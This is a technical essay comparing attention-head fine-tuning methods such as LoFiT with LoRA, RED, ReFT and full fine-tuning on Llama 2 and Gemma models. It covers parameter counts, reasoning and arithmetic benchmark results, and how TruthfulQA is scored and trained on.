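# Fine-tuning selected attention heads compared with LoRA, ReFT and full fine-tuning

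## What each method trains and how many parameters that takes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text before it. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developers set in a long first round of training on general text. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples of a particular task or behaviour, such as solving school arithmetic problems or keeping a correct answer when the user objects.

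Full fine-tuning trains every weight. For a model with about 6.7 billion weights stored at two bytes each, this produces a new file of about 13 gigabytes for each task. The usual optimizers also keep two running averages for each trained weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, so training memory grows with the number of trained weights. If a task has only a few hundred examples, a model with this many trainable weights can fit them without learning anything that generalizes.

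Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods train a small set of parameters and leave the rest of the model frozen. The best known is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. A narrower idea comes from interpretability research, which studies which parts of a network produce which behaviour. Researchers have traced some functions, such as retrieving a fact from earlier in the text, to particular attention heads. These are small units, and a model has hundreds or thousands of them. If a few dozen heads account for most of a behaviour, training only those heads might be enough to change it.

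Researchers have fine-tuned selected attention heads on reasoning, truthfulness and alignment tasks. They trained 128 parameters per head in some experiments and about two million in others, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing which.

### What an attention head computes

This section uses Llama 2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, as its example because several of the main experiments ran on it. The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads. For each token, it keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. A layer consists of a block of attention heads, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately.

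Write $x_t$ for the residual stream at token $t$, ignoring a normalisation step. A head has three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, each of which turns the 4,096 numbers into 128. They produce a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token up to and including it. The head compares the query with each key, converts the scores into weights $a_{ts}$ that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

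$$a_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\left(\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{128}}\right), \qquad z_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, W_V x_s$$

The result $z_t$ is the head's output, a vector of 128 numbers. It is still too short to add to the residual stream, and the output matrix $W_O$ does the conversion. In the usual description, the layer lays its 32 head outputs end to end, which makes 4,096 numbers, and multiplies them by one large $W_O$. The same operation looks simpler if one cuts $W_O$ into 32 slices, one per head:

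$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \sum_{i=1}^{32} W_O^{i}\, z_t^{i}$$

Each head adds its own term to a sum, so a method can change one head without changing the other 31 terms in that layer. A method can retrain the matrices on either side of $z$, or leave every matrix unchanged and edit $z$ during the forward pass.

### Methods that change weights

Full fine-tuning replaces every weight matrix $W$ in the model by

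$$W' = W + \Delta W$$

with no restriction on $\Delta W$. Training minimises the model's prediction error on the new examples, and any entry of any matrix may move.

LoRA keeps the same form but restricts the change to a product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \alpha B A$$

If $W$ maps $n_{\text{in}}$ numbers to $n_{\text{out}}$, then $A$ has $r$ rows and $n_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $B$ has $n_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns. The experimenter picks a small rank $r$, and the fixed constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. This gives $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ trained parameters per matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). For a square matrix of width 4,096 at rank 8, that is 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. After training, one can add the change to $W$, so the adapted model runs exactly as fast as the original.

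Head weight tuning is ordinary training on a restricted set of matrices. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, call their version supervised pinpoint tuning. They rank all heads by their effect on an unwanted behaviour and take the top $K$, the head budget. For each selected head $i$ they then train

$$W_M^{i\,\prime} = W_M^{i} + \Delta W_M^{i}, \qquad M \in \{Q, K, V, O\}$$

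again with no restriction on $\Delta W$. All the other heads stay frozen, and so do the feed-forward networks and the embeddings. Some models, Mistral and Llama 2-70B among them, share keys and values among groups of heads. There nobody can retrain one head's key matrix without altering its neighbours, so Chen and colleagues train only the query and output matrices, which halves the count per head.

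### Methods that change activations

The remaining methods leave every weight as it was and learn a small operation on the vectors that flow through the network.

A head offset is a learned vector $v$ of 128 numbers that the model adds to the output of one selected head:

$$z_t^{i} \leftarrow z_t^{i} + v^{i}$$

The vector is the same for every token and every input. Earlier work on steering models computed such vectors from the model's activations, without training. LoFiT (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024), the main example of head offsets, learns them by gradient descent instead.

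Head scaling multiplies a head's output where an offset adds to it. One version has a separate multiplier for each of the 128 dimensions, with $\odot$ for element-by-element multiplication:

$$z_t^{i} \leftarrow (1 + A^{i}) \odot z_t^{i}$$

LoFiT uses this version to choose its heads. A more extreme version has a single number per head, so that training can only turn the whole head up or down:

$$z_t^{i} \leftarrow (1 + \beta^{i})\, z_t^{i}$$

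Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, train one such $\beta$ for every head in the model, starting from zero. Since $W_O$ is applied directly to $z$, they can multiply the learned factor into $W_O$ after training, so the finished model needs no extra computation.

RED, short for representation editing, scales and shifts at once, but it works on a whole layer and selects no heads. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, define it as

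$$h \leftarrow s \odot h + b$$

where $h$ is the output of a layer's feed-forward network, and $s$ and $b$ are learned vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They start $s$ at all ones and $b$ at all zeros, so training begins from the unchanged model. Yin and colleagues, when they use RED as a baseline, apply it to the attention heads, because that placement did better in their preliminary runs. The count is the same either way on Llama 2-7B, since 32 head outputs of 128 numbers also come to 4,096. The two RED baselines are not quite the same method, though.

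LoReFT is the main version of representation fine-tuning, or ReFT. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, define its edit as

$$h \leftarrow h + R^{\top}(W h + b - R h)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream after a given layer. The matrix $R$ has $r$ rows at right angles to each other, which pick out $r$ directions in the 4,096-dimensional space. $Rh$ is where the vector currently lies along those directions, and $Wh + b$ is where the training would like it to lie. The formula moves it there and leaves the rest of $h$ alone. The target depends on $h$, so different inputs get different edits, which a head offset cannot do. LoReFT also acts only on a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. RED edits every position, including the tokens that the model generates.

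Head offsets and head weight tuning are easy to confuse because descriptions of both tend to give the percentage of heads tuned. Adding an offset $v$ to a head's output adds the fixed vector $W_O v$ to the residual stream and does nothing else in that layer. The head's queries and keys don't change, so for the same input it weights earlier tokens exactly as before. Retraining the head's matrices can change which tokens it attends to, what it takes from them and what it adds to the residual stream. In Llama 2-7B, tuning 3% of the heads (32 heads) trains 4,096 parameters with offsets and 67 million with weight tuning.

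### The counts on Llama 2-7B

| Method and setting | Working | Numbers trained | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head scaling, one multiplier per head, all heads | 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 0.00002% |
| Head offsets, 96 heads | 96 × 128 | 12,288 | 0.0002% |
| Head scaling, one multiplier per dimension, all heads | 1,024 × 128 | 131,072 | 0.002% |
| RED, all layers | 2 × 4,096 × 32 | 262,144 | 0.004% |
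| Head weight tuning, 1 head | 4 × 4,096 × 128 | 2,097,152 | 0.03% |
| LoReFT, rank 8, all layers | (2 × 8 × 4,096 + 8) × 32 | 2,097,408 | 0.03% |
| LoRA, rank 8, query and value matrices | 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) × 2 × 32 | 4,194,304 | 0.06% |
| Head weight tuning, 32 heads | 32 × 2,097,152 | 67,108,864 | 1% |
| Full fine-tuning | every weight | about 6.7 billion | 100% |

The settings for offsets, RED, LoReFT and LoRA are the ones Yin and colleagues used on this model, except that they lowered LoReFT's rank to 4 for one dataset. The 96 heads are their larger budget, a little under 10% of all heads.

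Training only a few attention heads can still involve many parameters. Retraining one head takes as many parameters as LoReFT uses for the whole network, to within a few hundred. Two heads take as many as LoRA, and 32 selected heads take sixteen times as many as LoRA, though still about a hundred times fewer than full fine-tuning. LoRA can be so small because it shares parameters between heads. At rank 8, it trains 65,536 parameters for the query matrix of an entire layer, or 2,048 for each of the layer's 32 heads, while unrestricted training of one head's query matrix takes 524,288. The argument for head weight tuning over LoRA therefore has to be that confining the change to a few heads does less damage to the model's other abilities.

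The number of trained parameters determines the size of the stored file and the memory the optimizer needs, but it is a much poorer guide to computing time. The error signal still has to travel back through the frozen layers to reach the trained parameters, so a method that trains 12,288 parameters is nowhere near 340 times faster than one that trains 4.19 million.

### Why the ratios need care

Papers on these methods often state how many times fewer parameters a method trains than LoRA. That number depends on several choices.

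Selecting which heads to change may itself involve training. LoFiT first learns per-dimension multipliers for all 1,024 heads, keeps the heads whose multipliers changed most, and discards the multipliers. The final model contains 12,288 learned numbers, but the selection step trains another 131,072, for a total of 143,360. LoFiT's final count is 21 times smaller than RED's and about 340 times smaller than LoRA's. Its total is just over half of RED's count and about 3% of LoRA's, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Which count is right depends on the purpose. Only the final numbers matter for storing a thousand adapted versions of one model. But it seems wrong to ignore the discarded ones when judging how easily a method could overfit a few hundred examples, because LoFiT uses the same examples to choose the heads.

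Selecting heads can also take a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues use path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt and measures how much the model's answer shifts. This trains no parameters, but each head must be measured separately on every prompt. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reuses the method as a baseline in a model with 576 heads and scores all of them on 128 items, which makes 73,728 combinations of head and item. The baseline then tunes 32 heads, which is 5.6% of the heads in that model but would be 3.1% of those in Llama 2-7B, so head counts are not directly comparable across models.

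LoRA's size varies even more, by a factor of about thirteen across these papers, because the experimenter chooses both the rank and the matrices it covers. In the setup of Yin and colleagues, it trains 0.06% of Llama 2-7B's parameters. Wu, Liu and colleagues report that RED is 32 times smaller than their LoRA baseline, which puts that baseline at 8.4 million parameters, or 0.12%. In the commonsense reasoning benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues adopt, LoRA trains 0.826% of the same model, or roughly 56 million parameters. Retraining 32 heads takes about 1.2 times as many parameters as this largest LoRA, compared with sixteen times as many as the smallest. Yin and colleagues appear to have chosen their small LoRA fairly, since they also tried other ranks and covering the feed-forward layers, and found that rank 8 on queries and values gave the best balance on small datasets.

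LoRA's parameter count also depends on the shape of the matrices it adapts. Llama 3.2-1B shares values between heads, so its value matrix maps 2,048 numbers to 512. At rank 1, LoRA trains 4,096 parameters for each layer's query matrix and 2,560 for its value matrix. Over 16 layers that makes 106,496, the figure Oikarinen and colleagues list for LoRA on this model. Their method trains 512 parameters on the same model, so LoRA trains 208 times as many even at its lowest possible rank.

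An appendix to *ReFT* recommends that LoReFT use the same edit for tokens at the start and end of the prompt, which halves the number of trained parameters compared with learning separate edits. It also advises starting with a rank below 32, because higher ranks did not always help. In their Llama 2-7B experiments, Wu, Arora and colleagues report that LoReFT's trained parameters equal 0.0019% to 0.031% of the model's parameter count.

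### Which comparisons exist

Nobody has compared all these methods on the same tasks. Yin and colleagues compare head offsets with LoRA, RED and LoReFT, but not with full fine-tuning. Oikarinen and colleagues compare head scaling with LoRA and two related methods. They also tried full fine-tuning on some of their datasets but omit the results, saying only that it performed considerably worse and needed far more computation. The published comparisons between selected heads and full fine-tuning cover sycophancy (a model's tendency to give in to the user) and arithmetic, and mostly concern head weight tuning.

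Some evidence suggests that LoRA matches full fine-tuning. If it does, and offsets match LoRA, one could infer that offsets match full fine-tuning, though only indirectly. Wu, Arora and colleagues report results for Llama 2-7B trained on a dataset of instructions and answers, with GPT-4 judging how often the model's replies beat those of an older OpenAI model. Full fine-tuning won 80.9% of the time, LoRA 81.5%, RED 81.7% and LoReFT 85.6%. On GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, full fine-tuning of the much smaller RoBERTa-base did slightly better than the other methods, averaging 85.6 against 84.7 for LoRA, 84.3 for RED and 84.2 for LoReFT. Only the LoReFT figures come from new runs. The others are taken from the RED paper, so the methods did not all get the same tuning effort.

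LoReFT trains fewer parameters than LoRA and scored lower on arithmetic, averaging 42.6% to LoRA's 46.9% on four sets of maths word problems with the first-generation LLaMA-7B. In the same paper, LoReFT beat LoRA on commonsense questions, by 81.8% to 77.6% on Llama 2-7B. Wu, Arora and colleagues suggest that an edit to the prompt loses its effect over a long chain of written reasoning. If so, the problem may not affect head offsets, which LoFiT adds again at every generated token. If arithmetic simply needs more trained parameters, offsets should do even worse than LoReFT.

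The indirect comparison between LoFiT and full fine-tuning, through LoRA, is also weak because the two LoRA setups differed. LoFiT matched a LoRA with 4.2 million parameters, trained on at most 500 examples. The LoRA in the instruction-following comparison had twice as many parameters and far more training data. LoFiT may have tied with LoRA only because LoRA had too little data to use its extra parameters, so the tie gives little reason to expect LoFiT to match full fine-tuning when examples are plentiful.

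## LoFiT against LoRA, RED and ReFT on six reasoning and question-answering tasks

Yin and colleagues reported that LoFiT performed comparably to LoRA and similar methods while training 20 to 200 times fewer parameters. With Llama 2-7B, that is roughly right on five of the six tasks below, but LoRA is clearly better on the sixth, a set of arithmetic word problems.

The first version of the paper, from June 2024, compared LoFiT with LoRA and RED on three tasks that were already common in steering research. Yin and colleagues revised it in October 2024 for the NeurIPS conference, adding four more tasks and LoReFT as a baseline. One of the original three tasks, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It is relevant here only because the averages include its scores.

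### How LoFiT selects and trains heads

The selection step attaches a vector $A_l^i$ of per-dimension multipliers to every head $i$ in every layer $l$. The multipliers start at random values very close to zero, so the model at first behaves almost exactly as it did before. Training then minimises the usual prediction error plus a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(A) + \lambda \sum_{l,i} \lVert A_l^i \rVert_1$$

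The second term is an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of all multipliers, weighted by a constant $\lambda$. It pulls every multiplier towards zero with the same force, whatever its size, so a multiplier stays large only if this reduces the prediction error by more than it adds to the penalty. LoFiT scores each head by the length of its vector, $\lVert A_l^i \rVert$, and keeps the $K$ heads with the highest scores.

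The second step discards the multipliers and returns to the original model. It adds an offset vector to each of the $K$ selected heads, starts the offsets near zero, and trains them on the same examples. The finished model adds these offsets at every token, including the ones it generates.

LoFiT selects heads by training multipliers, then trains offsets on the selected heads. Yin and colleagues also tried selecting heads by training offsets on all of them and keeping those with the longest offsets, but this picked worse heads on average. They guess that multipliers leave the selection step less room to overfit because they can only amplify or suppress what a head already computes. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, object that the heads most worth scaling need not be the heads most worth shifting. They also point out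 that the user has to set $K$ by hand, and that LoFiT cannot revise its choice of heads once offset training begins.

To test whether the choice of heads matters, Yin and colleagues used each of five methods to select about 3% of heads, then trained offsets on them. The table gives the results for MQuAKE and CLUTRR, two reasoning tasks described below, averaged over three models.

| How the heads were chosen | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
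|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.1 | 88.2 |
| Longest offsets after training offsets on all heads | 71.4 | 88.6 |
| Heads whose outputs best predict a correct answer | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Layers whose outputs best predict a correct answer | 72.7 | 85.2 |
| LoFiT's multipliers | 73.0 | 88.7 |

On MQuAKE, LoFiT's heads beat random ones by 4.9 points, but two selection methods that need less compute come within half a point of LoFiT's. On CLUTRR, random heads do almost as well as LoFiT's, and on Llama 2-13B they do better, at 90.7% against 89.7%. Using the heads LoFiT picked for MQuAKE on CLUTRR gives scores within 0.2 points of those from CLUTRR's own heads on every model. Using CLUTRR's heads on MQuAKE lowers the score by between 0.5 and 4.8 points.

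Head selection is stable across random seeds. On Llama 2-7B, two runs on the same task agreed on at least 29 of the 32 selected heads. The sets for MQuAKE and CLUTRR had only about five heads in common. The selection is therefore task-specific, but on CLUTRR this makes almost no difference to accuracy.

This may be because the answers in CLUTRR are all family relations, so an offset can help just by making certain words more likely. When Yin and colleagues converted some of the offsets learned on CLUTRR into the tokens they promote most, they found words such as "cousin", "father", "sister" and "uncle". Many heads could probably make such words more likely.

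### The tasks and the training set-up

MQuAKE tests whether a model can reason from a changed fact. The model must imagine that a false statement is true, then answer a two-step question that depends on it. In CLUTRR, the model reads a story of a few sentences about a fictional family and must combine two stated relations to work out how two of the characters are related. Yin and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt to assume the story is true, because the models sometimes responded that real people with those names were not related in that way.

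The four added tasks are more ordinary benchmarks. SIQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge of hard school science questions, BoolQ of true-or-false questions about a passage, and SVAMP of short arithmetic word problems. For SVAMP, the model writes an equation for each problem and is graded only on the answer the equation produces, so the equation need not match the reference solution.

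No task has more than 500 training examples. MQuAKE has 134, CLUTRR has 300, and SIQA, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ have 100 each. Training runs for five passes over the data in batches of eight, or about 85 updates on MQuAKE. A method with millions of parameters is unlikely to make much use of them in so few updates.

Yin and colleagues used the base versions of Llama 2-7B, Llama 2-13B and Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. These versions have had no training to follow instructions, which lowers their scores before fine-tuning. Llama 2-7B starts at 18.9% on MQuAKE and 64.7% on CLUTRR, where an answer has to match the reference exactly. Some of the improvement from any fine-tuning method probably comes from the model learning the answer format.

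Steering without training helps much less than LoFiT. Inference-time intervention adds vectors to selected heads, computed from the difference between the model's activations on good and bad answers. It raises Llama 2-7B to 34.5% on MQuAKE and 68.2% on CLUTRR. LoFiT changes the same number of heads, 32, and reaches 73.4% and 89.7%. The vectors in the two methods have the same form, so the gap comes mainly from LoFiT's training of them.

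### Scores on MQuAKE and CLUTRR

For the comparison with LoRA and RED, Yin and colleagues increased the share of attention heads that LoFiT tunes to about 10%, which is 96 heads on Llama 2-7B, 160 on Llama 2-13B and 48 on Gemma-7B. Each score is the average of two runs. The last column shows the average given in the paper, which includes TruthfulQA.

| Model | Method | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Mean of the two | Average with TruthfulQA |
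|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | LoFiT | 73.7 | 92.0 | 82.9 | 74.1 |
| | LoRA | 75.0 | 91.1 | 83.1 | 72.6 |
| | RED | 75.9 | 89.1 | 82.5 | 74.5 |
| Llama 2-13B | LoFiT | 76.3 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 75.6 |
| | LoRA | 76.4 | 92.2 | 84.3 | 75.1 |
| | RED | 76.4 | 93.8 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| Gemma-7B | LoFiT | 73.7 | 91.2 | 82.5 | 75.9 |
| | LoRA | 75.7 | 92.9 | 84.3 | 77.1 |
| | RED | 71.9 | 90.2 | 81.1 | 75.2 |

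In the paper's averages, LoFiT beats LoRA by 1.5 points on Llama 2-7B and 0.5 on Llama 2-13B, and trails it by 1.2 on Gemma-7B. But these averages include TruthfulQA twice, once for each of its two scoring rules, and the two reasoning tasks, MQuAKE and CLUTRR, only once each. LoFiT's lead on the Llama models comes entirely from TruthfulQA. On the two reasoning tasks alone, LoFiT is level with LoRA on both Llama models and almost two points behind on Gemma-7B.

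Most of these differences are too small to be strong evidence that one method is better. CLUTRR has 450 test questions, so LoFiT's lead of 0.9 points on Llama 2-7B is four questions. LoRA's lead of 1.3 points on MQuAKE, which has 864 test questions, is about eleven. At these levels of accuracy, the standard error of a single score is about 1.3 points on CLUTRR and 1.5 on MQuAKE. The error on a difference between two methods may be smaller than those figures suggest, since both methods are tested on the same questions.

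Two runs also give almost no idea of how much the scores normally vary, though they can reveal a method that fails badly with an unlucky seed. Both runs use the same test questions, so they don't show how much the scores depend on which questions are in the test set. I would read the Llama results as a tie on these two tasks. On Gemma-7B, LoRA scores higher on both, by 2.0 and 1.7 points, which is weak evidence that it is slightly better there.

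RED has the best average of the three methods on Llama 2-7B and the highest score on CLUTRR with the 13B model. It has no selection step, so these results do not suggest that matching LoRA requires selecting particular heads. LoFiT's advantage over RED is a smaller final model at about the same accuracy.

### How accuracy depends on examples and heads

The number of training examples affects the comparison more than the choice of model does. When Yin and colleagues varied the number, LoFiT outperformed both LoRA and RED with 100 examples or fewer. The three methods performed equally well with 300 to 1,000 examples.

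This is consistent with the larger methods overfitting small training sets. A LoRA with 4.19 million parameters can fit 50 examples in many ways, most of which do not generalize to new questions. LoFiT's offsets give it fewer ways to overfit. This restriction helps less as the training set grows and should eventually hurt, but LoFiT has not fallen behind by 1,000 examples, where the curve ends.

LoFiT's advantage also seems to fade quickly as the training set grows. MQuAKE has 134 training examples, just outside the range where LoFiT leads. In the main comparison, LoRA scores higher than LoFiT on MQuAKE with all three models, though by only 0.1 points on the largest.

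Performance improves as the number of tuned heads, $K$, rises to 10 to 20% of all heads, then levels off. On Llama 2-7B, that range is roughly 100 to 200 heads, or 13,000 to 26,000 offset parameters. Yin and colleagues think smaller budgets do worse because fewer than 10,000 parameters are not expressive enough. They recommend tuning 3% of heads when keeping the stored file small matters most, and 10% otherwise.

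The two budgets can be compared directly on the reasoning tasks:

| Model | MQuAKE, 3% of heads | MQuAKE, 10% | CLUTRR, 3% of heads | CLUTRR, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 73.4 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| Llama 2-13B | 76.2 | 76.3 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 69.4 | 73.7 | 86.7 | 91.2 |

Tripling the number of tuned heads improves Gemma-7B by more than four points on both CLUTRR and MQuAKE. The Llama models gain over two points on CLUTRR and almost nothing on MQuAKE, and Llama 2-7B gets slightly worse on TruthfulQA. The extra heads may not account for all of these gains, because the learning rate also differed in most cases. LoFiT needed a higher rate to train stably with few heads.

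The CLUTRR results are slightly awkward for the idea that a few heads are responsible for a behaviour. CLUTRR is the task where the choice of heads hardly matters, and also the one where the Llama models benefit most from tuning more heads. LoFiT's heads on CLUTRR seem to be useful mainly as places to put parameters. The Llama results on MQuAKE fit the idea better, since tuning the right 3% of heads works nearly as well as tuning 10%.

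### Commonsense questions and maths problems

On the four added tasks, LoFiT does slightly worse than LoRA, averaging 1.3 points lower on both Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B. Yin and colleagues suggest that these tasks benefit from more parameter updates than LoFiT makes.

With the 7B model, nearly all of LoFiT's deficit against LoRA comes from SVAMP, where LoFiT scores 52.3% and LoRA 56.7%. Averaged over the four tasks, that 4.4-point gap accounts for 1.1 points of the deficit. The remaining gap of about 0.2 points comes from SIQA, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ, where LoFiT trails by an average of roughly a quarter of a point per task, too little to count as a real commonsense deficit.

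On the three commonsense tasks, LoFiT was, if anything, slightly behind LoRA on the 7B model, even though each task had 100 training examples, a size at which the training-size curve shows LoFiT ahead. LoFiT's advantage with very little data therefore seems to depend on the task and may not hold for a new one.

LoRA's advantage over LoFiT on SVAMP could come from having more parameters or from making a more flexible kind of edit, and the LoFiT experiments don't show which. If LoFiT simply had too few parameters, adding heads should keep helping, but accuracy generally levels off at 10 to 20% of heads. This counts somewhat against the first explanation, though SVAMP may not follow the general pattern. There is also reason to expect a limit, because all the offsets in one layer add up to a single fixed vector in the residual stream. More heads allow a better choice of that vector, but it is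 still the same vector whether the problem calls for addition or division. LoRA changes the weight matrices, so its effect depends on the problem.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it used one kind of edit, low-rank weight changes, and varied its size widely. The study trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 76% before training, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school maths problems. It compared supervised training, where the model imitates written solutions, with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own solutions and training rewards the correct ones.

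Supervised training reached 83% with 13 trained parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters. On SVAMP, LoFiT uses supervised training with about 12,000 parameters, well below that level, while LoRA uses 4.19 million. This supports Yin and colleagues' explanation, since even edits that respond to the input seem to need many parameters when a model learns maths by imitation.

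Morris and colleagues hypothesize that this is because supervised training can't separate the reasoning the model needs from the wording and other details in a written solution that don't affect whether the answer is right, so it has to store both. A reward, in their account, carries much less information, but all of it concerns whether the answer was correct.

If that is the full explanation, SVAMP should be a mild case, because its training targets are bare equations with little incidental wording. But Qwen may also be unusually easy to improve on maths. Morris and colleagues found that it needed fewer parameters than Llama at every scale, and mention that its original training may have included similar problems. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) repeated this kind of tiny update on more models, using reinforcement learning. With four or fewer trained parameters, accuracy on Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B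 and DeepSeek-7B moved by at most 1.9 points on either of the two main maths tasks, while Qwen2.5-7B achieved much of LoRA's gain on one of the two accuracy measures. The Qwen results may therefore understate how many parameters a Llama model needs.

Wu, Arora and colleagues suggested that LoReFT is weak on arithmetic because its prompt edits fade. That can hardly explain LoFiT's weakness, since LoFiT trails by 4.4 points on SVAMP even though its edits don't fade and it doesn't produce a long chain of reasoning there. I suspect that both the number of parameters and the fixed offset contribute. Training a LoRA with about 12,000 parameters on the same SVAMP examples would be a better test than further argument.

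Yin and colleagues released code with data and training scripts for only TruthfulQA, MQuAKE and CLUTRR. Checking the SVAMP result requires rebuilding that experiment from the paper's description.

### Is it really 20 to 200 times fewer parameters?

The lower figure refers to RED and the higher one to LoRA. For the final model, the claim is actually too modest, since the ratio to LoRA is above 200 on all three models. Counting the multipliers from the selection step brings it down to below 30:

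| Model | Offsets in the final model | Multipliers in the selection step | LoRA's size relative to the offsets | LoRA's size relative to both steps | RED's size relative to both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 12,288 | 131,072 | 341 times | 29 times | 1.8 times |
| Llama 2-13B | 20,480 | 204,800 | 320 times | 29 times | 1.8 times |
| Gemma-7B | 12,288 | 114,688 | 261 times | 25 times | 1.8 times |

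LoFiT also requires two rounds of training. According to the paper, LoFiT's memory use is similar to that of other parameter-efficient methods, so someone with one model and one task saves little by choosing it.

The comparison with LoRA also depends on LoRA's rank. At rank 1, with the same matrices, LoRA would train 524,288 parameters on Llama 2-7B, which is 43 times as many as LoFiT's final model instead of 341 times. Yin and colleagues looked for the LoRA configuration that performed best overall, but a fair test of parameter efficiency would also look for the smallest one that matches LoFiT.

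### How strong were the baselines?

The most obvious thing to question is where Yin and colleagues applied LoRA, which was only to the query and value matrices. This is a standard choice, which *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) traces to the original LoRA paper. But Morris and colleagues cite later work in which LoRA performs best when applied to the feed-forward networks as well as attention. Yin and colleagues did test the feed-forward layers before choosing the query and value matrices alone for every task.

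That is a sensible way to choose one configuration for every task, but less suited to finding LoRA's best score on each. LoFiT's penalty weight and both of its learning rates were tuned separately for each model and dataset, while LoRA kept the same rank and placement throughout and had only its learning rate tuned. If more parameters do help on SVAMP, a larger LoRA might have scored higher there, and LoFiT's deficit of 4.4 points could be an underestimate. The small LoRA was probably the right baseline for the tasks with 100 examples.

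LoReFT is harder to compare fairly because it has more settings that matter. The user chooses its rank, which layers to edit, and how many tokens at the start and end of the prompt to edit. A poor score may reflect these choices more than the method. Lai and colleagues report that LoReFT's results depended on finding the right number and choice of layers. I would put little weight on any win for LoFiT over LoReFT in this study.

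LoFiT is also sensitive to its settings, and its own inventors did the tuning in this comparison. When Lai and colleagues later ran it as a baseline, with 200 training examples per task and newer models, it performed worse than LoRA.

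## Truthfulness training and what it does to other abilities

LoFiT's small lead over LoRA in the Llama averages comes from TruthfulQA. Yin and colleagues also used this benchmark in their only test of side effects, where they trained a model to be truthful and then tested it on other kinds of questions. LoFiT was the only method that did not lower the average score on those questions, but the differences are small and come from a single model.

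### How TruthfulQA works

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, written to elicit common falsehoods from a model. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. People often write such things, so a model that predicts text well gives them a high probability. Lin and colleagues tested questions on GPT-3 and dropped any that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them.

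An answer counts as truthful if it makes no false claims. A model could therefore get a perfect truthfulness score by always replying "No comment", so the benchmark also rates how informative each answer is.

Yin and colleagues mainly use the multiple-choice version. The model never sees the options side by side. The evaluator instead takes each candidate answer $a$ separately and computes its log probability as a continuation of the question $q$:

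$$s(a) = \sum_t \log p(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

MC1 has one true answer and several false ones, and the model gets the point only if the true one has the highest $s$. MC2 has several true answers, and the score is their share of the total probability:

$$\text{MC2} = \frac{\sum_{a \in \text{true}} e^{s(a)}}{\sum_{a \in \text{all}} e^{s(a)}}$$

Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark only for models that had not trained on its questions, and suspected that even showing a model a few examples would make it look more truthful than it is. Yin and colleagues follow later practice and train on part of the benchmark. They use 326 questions for training, 82 for tuning and 407 for testing, then swap the halves and repeat. The test questions are new to the model, but the same people wrote them in the same style as the training questions.

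### Why LoFiT uses preference training here

On the reasoning tasks, LoFiT learns to imitate correct answers. On TruthfulQA, it uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of a true answer $a^+$ and a false answer $a^-$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid q)}{\pi_0(a^+ \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^- \mid q)}{\pi_0(a^- \mid q)}\right]\right)$$

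Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the frozen original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant that Yin and colleagues set to 0.5. The loss falls when the true answer gains probability relative to the false one.

Yin and colleagues chose DPO because Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, had found supervised fine-tuning ineffective. Li and colleagues trained every weight of the first-generation LLaMA-7B on 5% of the questions, or about 40. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 25.7% to 24.2%, but the share of truthful written answers rose from 31.6% to 47.1%. This is rather thin evidence against using supervised fine-tuning to train a few offsets on 326 questions. A better reason for DPO is that, like MC1, it compares the probabilities of true and false answers, so the training objective is close to the test.

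### Trained offsets against untrained ones

Inference-time intervention, or ITI, is the method that made TruthfulQA popular for head edits. Li and colleagues train a linear classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. The best single head in LLaMA-7B reached 83.3% accuracy. ITI keeps the $K$ heads with the most accurate classifiers and adds a vector to each:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\, \sigma_\theta\, \theta$$

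The direction $\theta$ runs from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, and $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the outputs along $\theta$. The user sets the strength $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is too high, the model replies "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but unhelpful.

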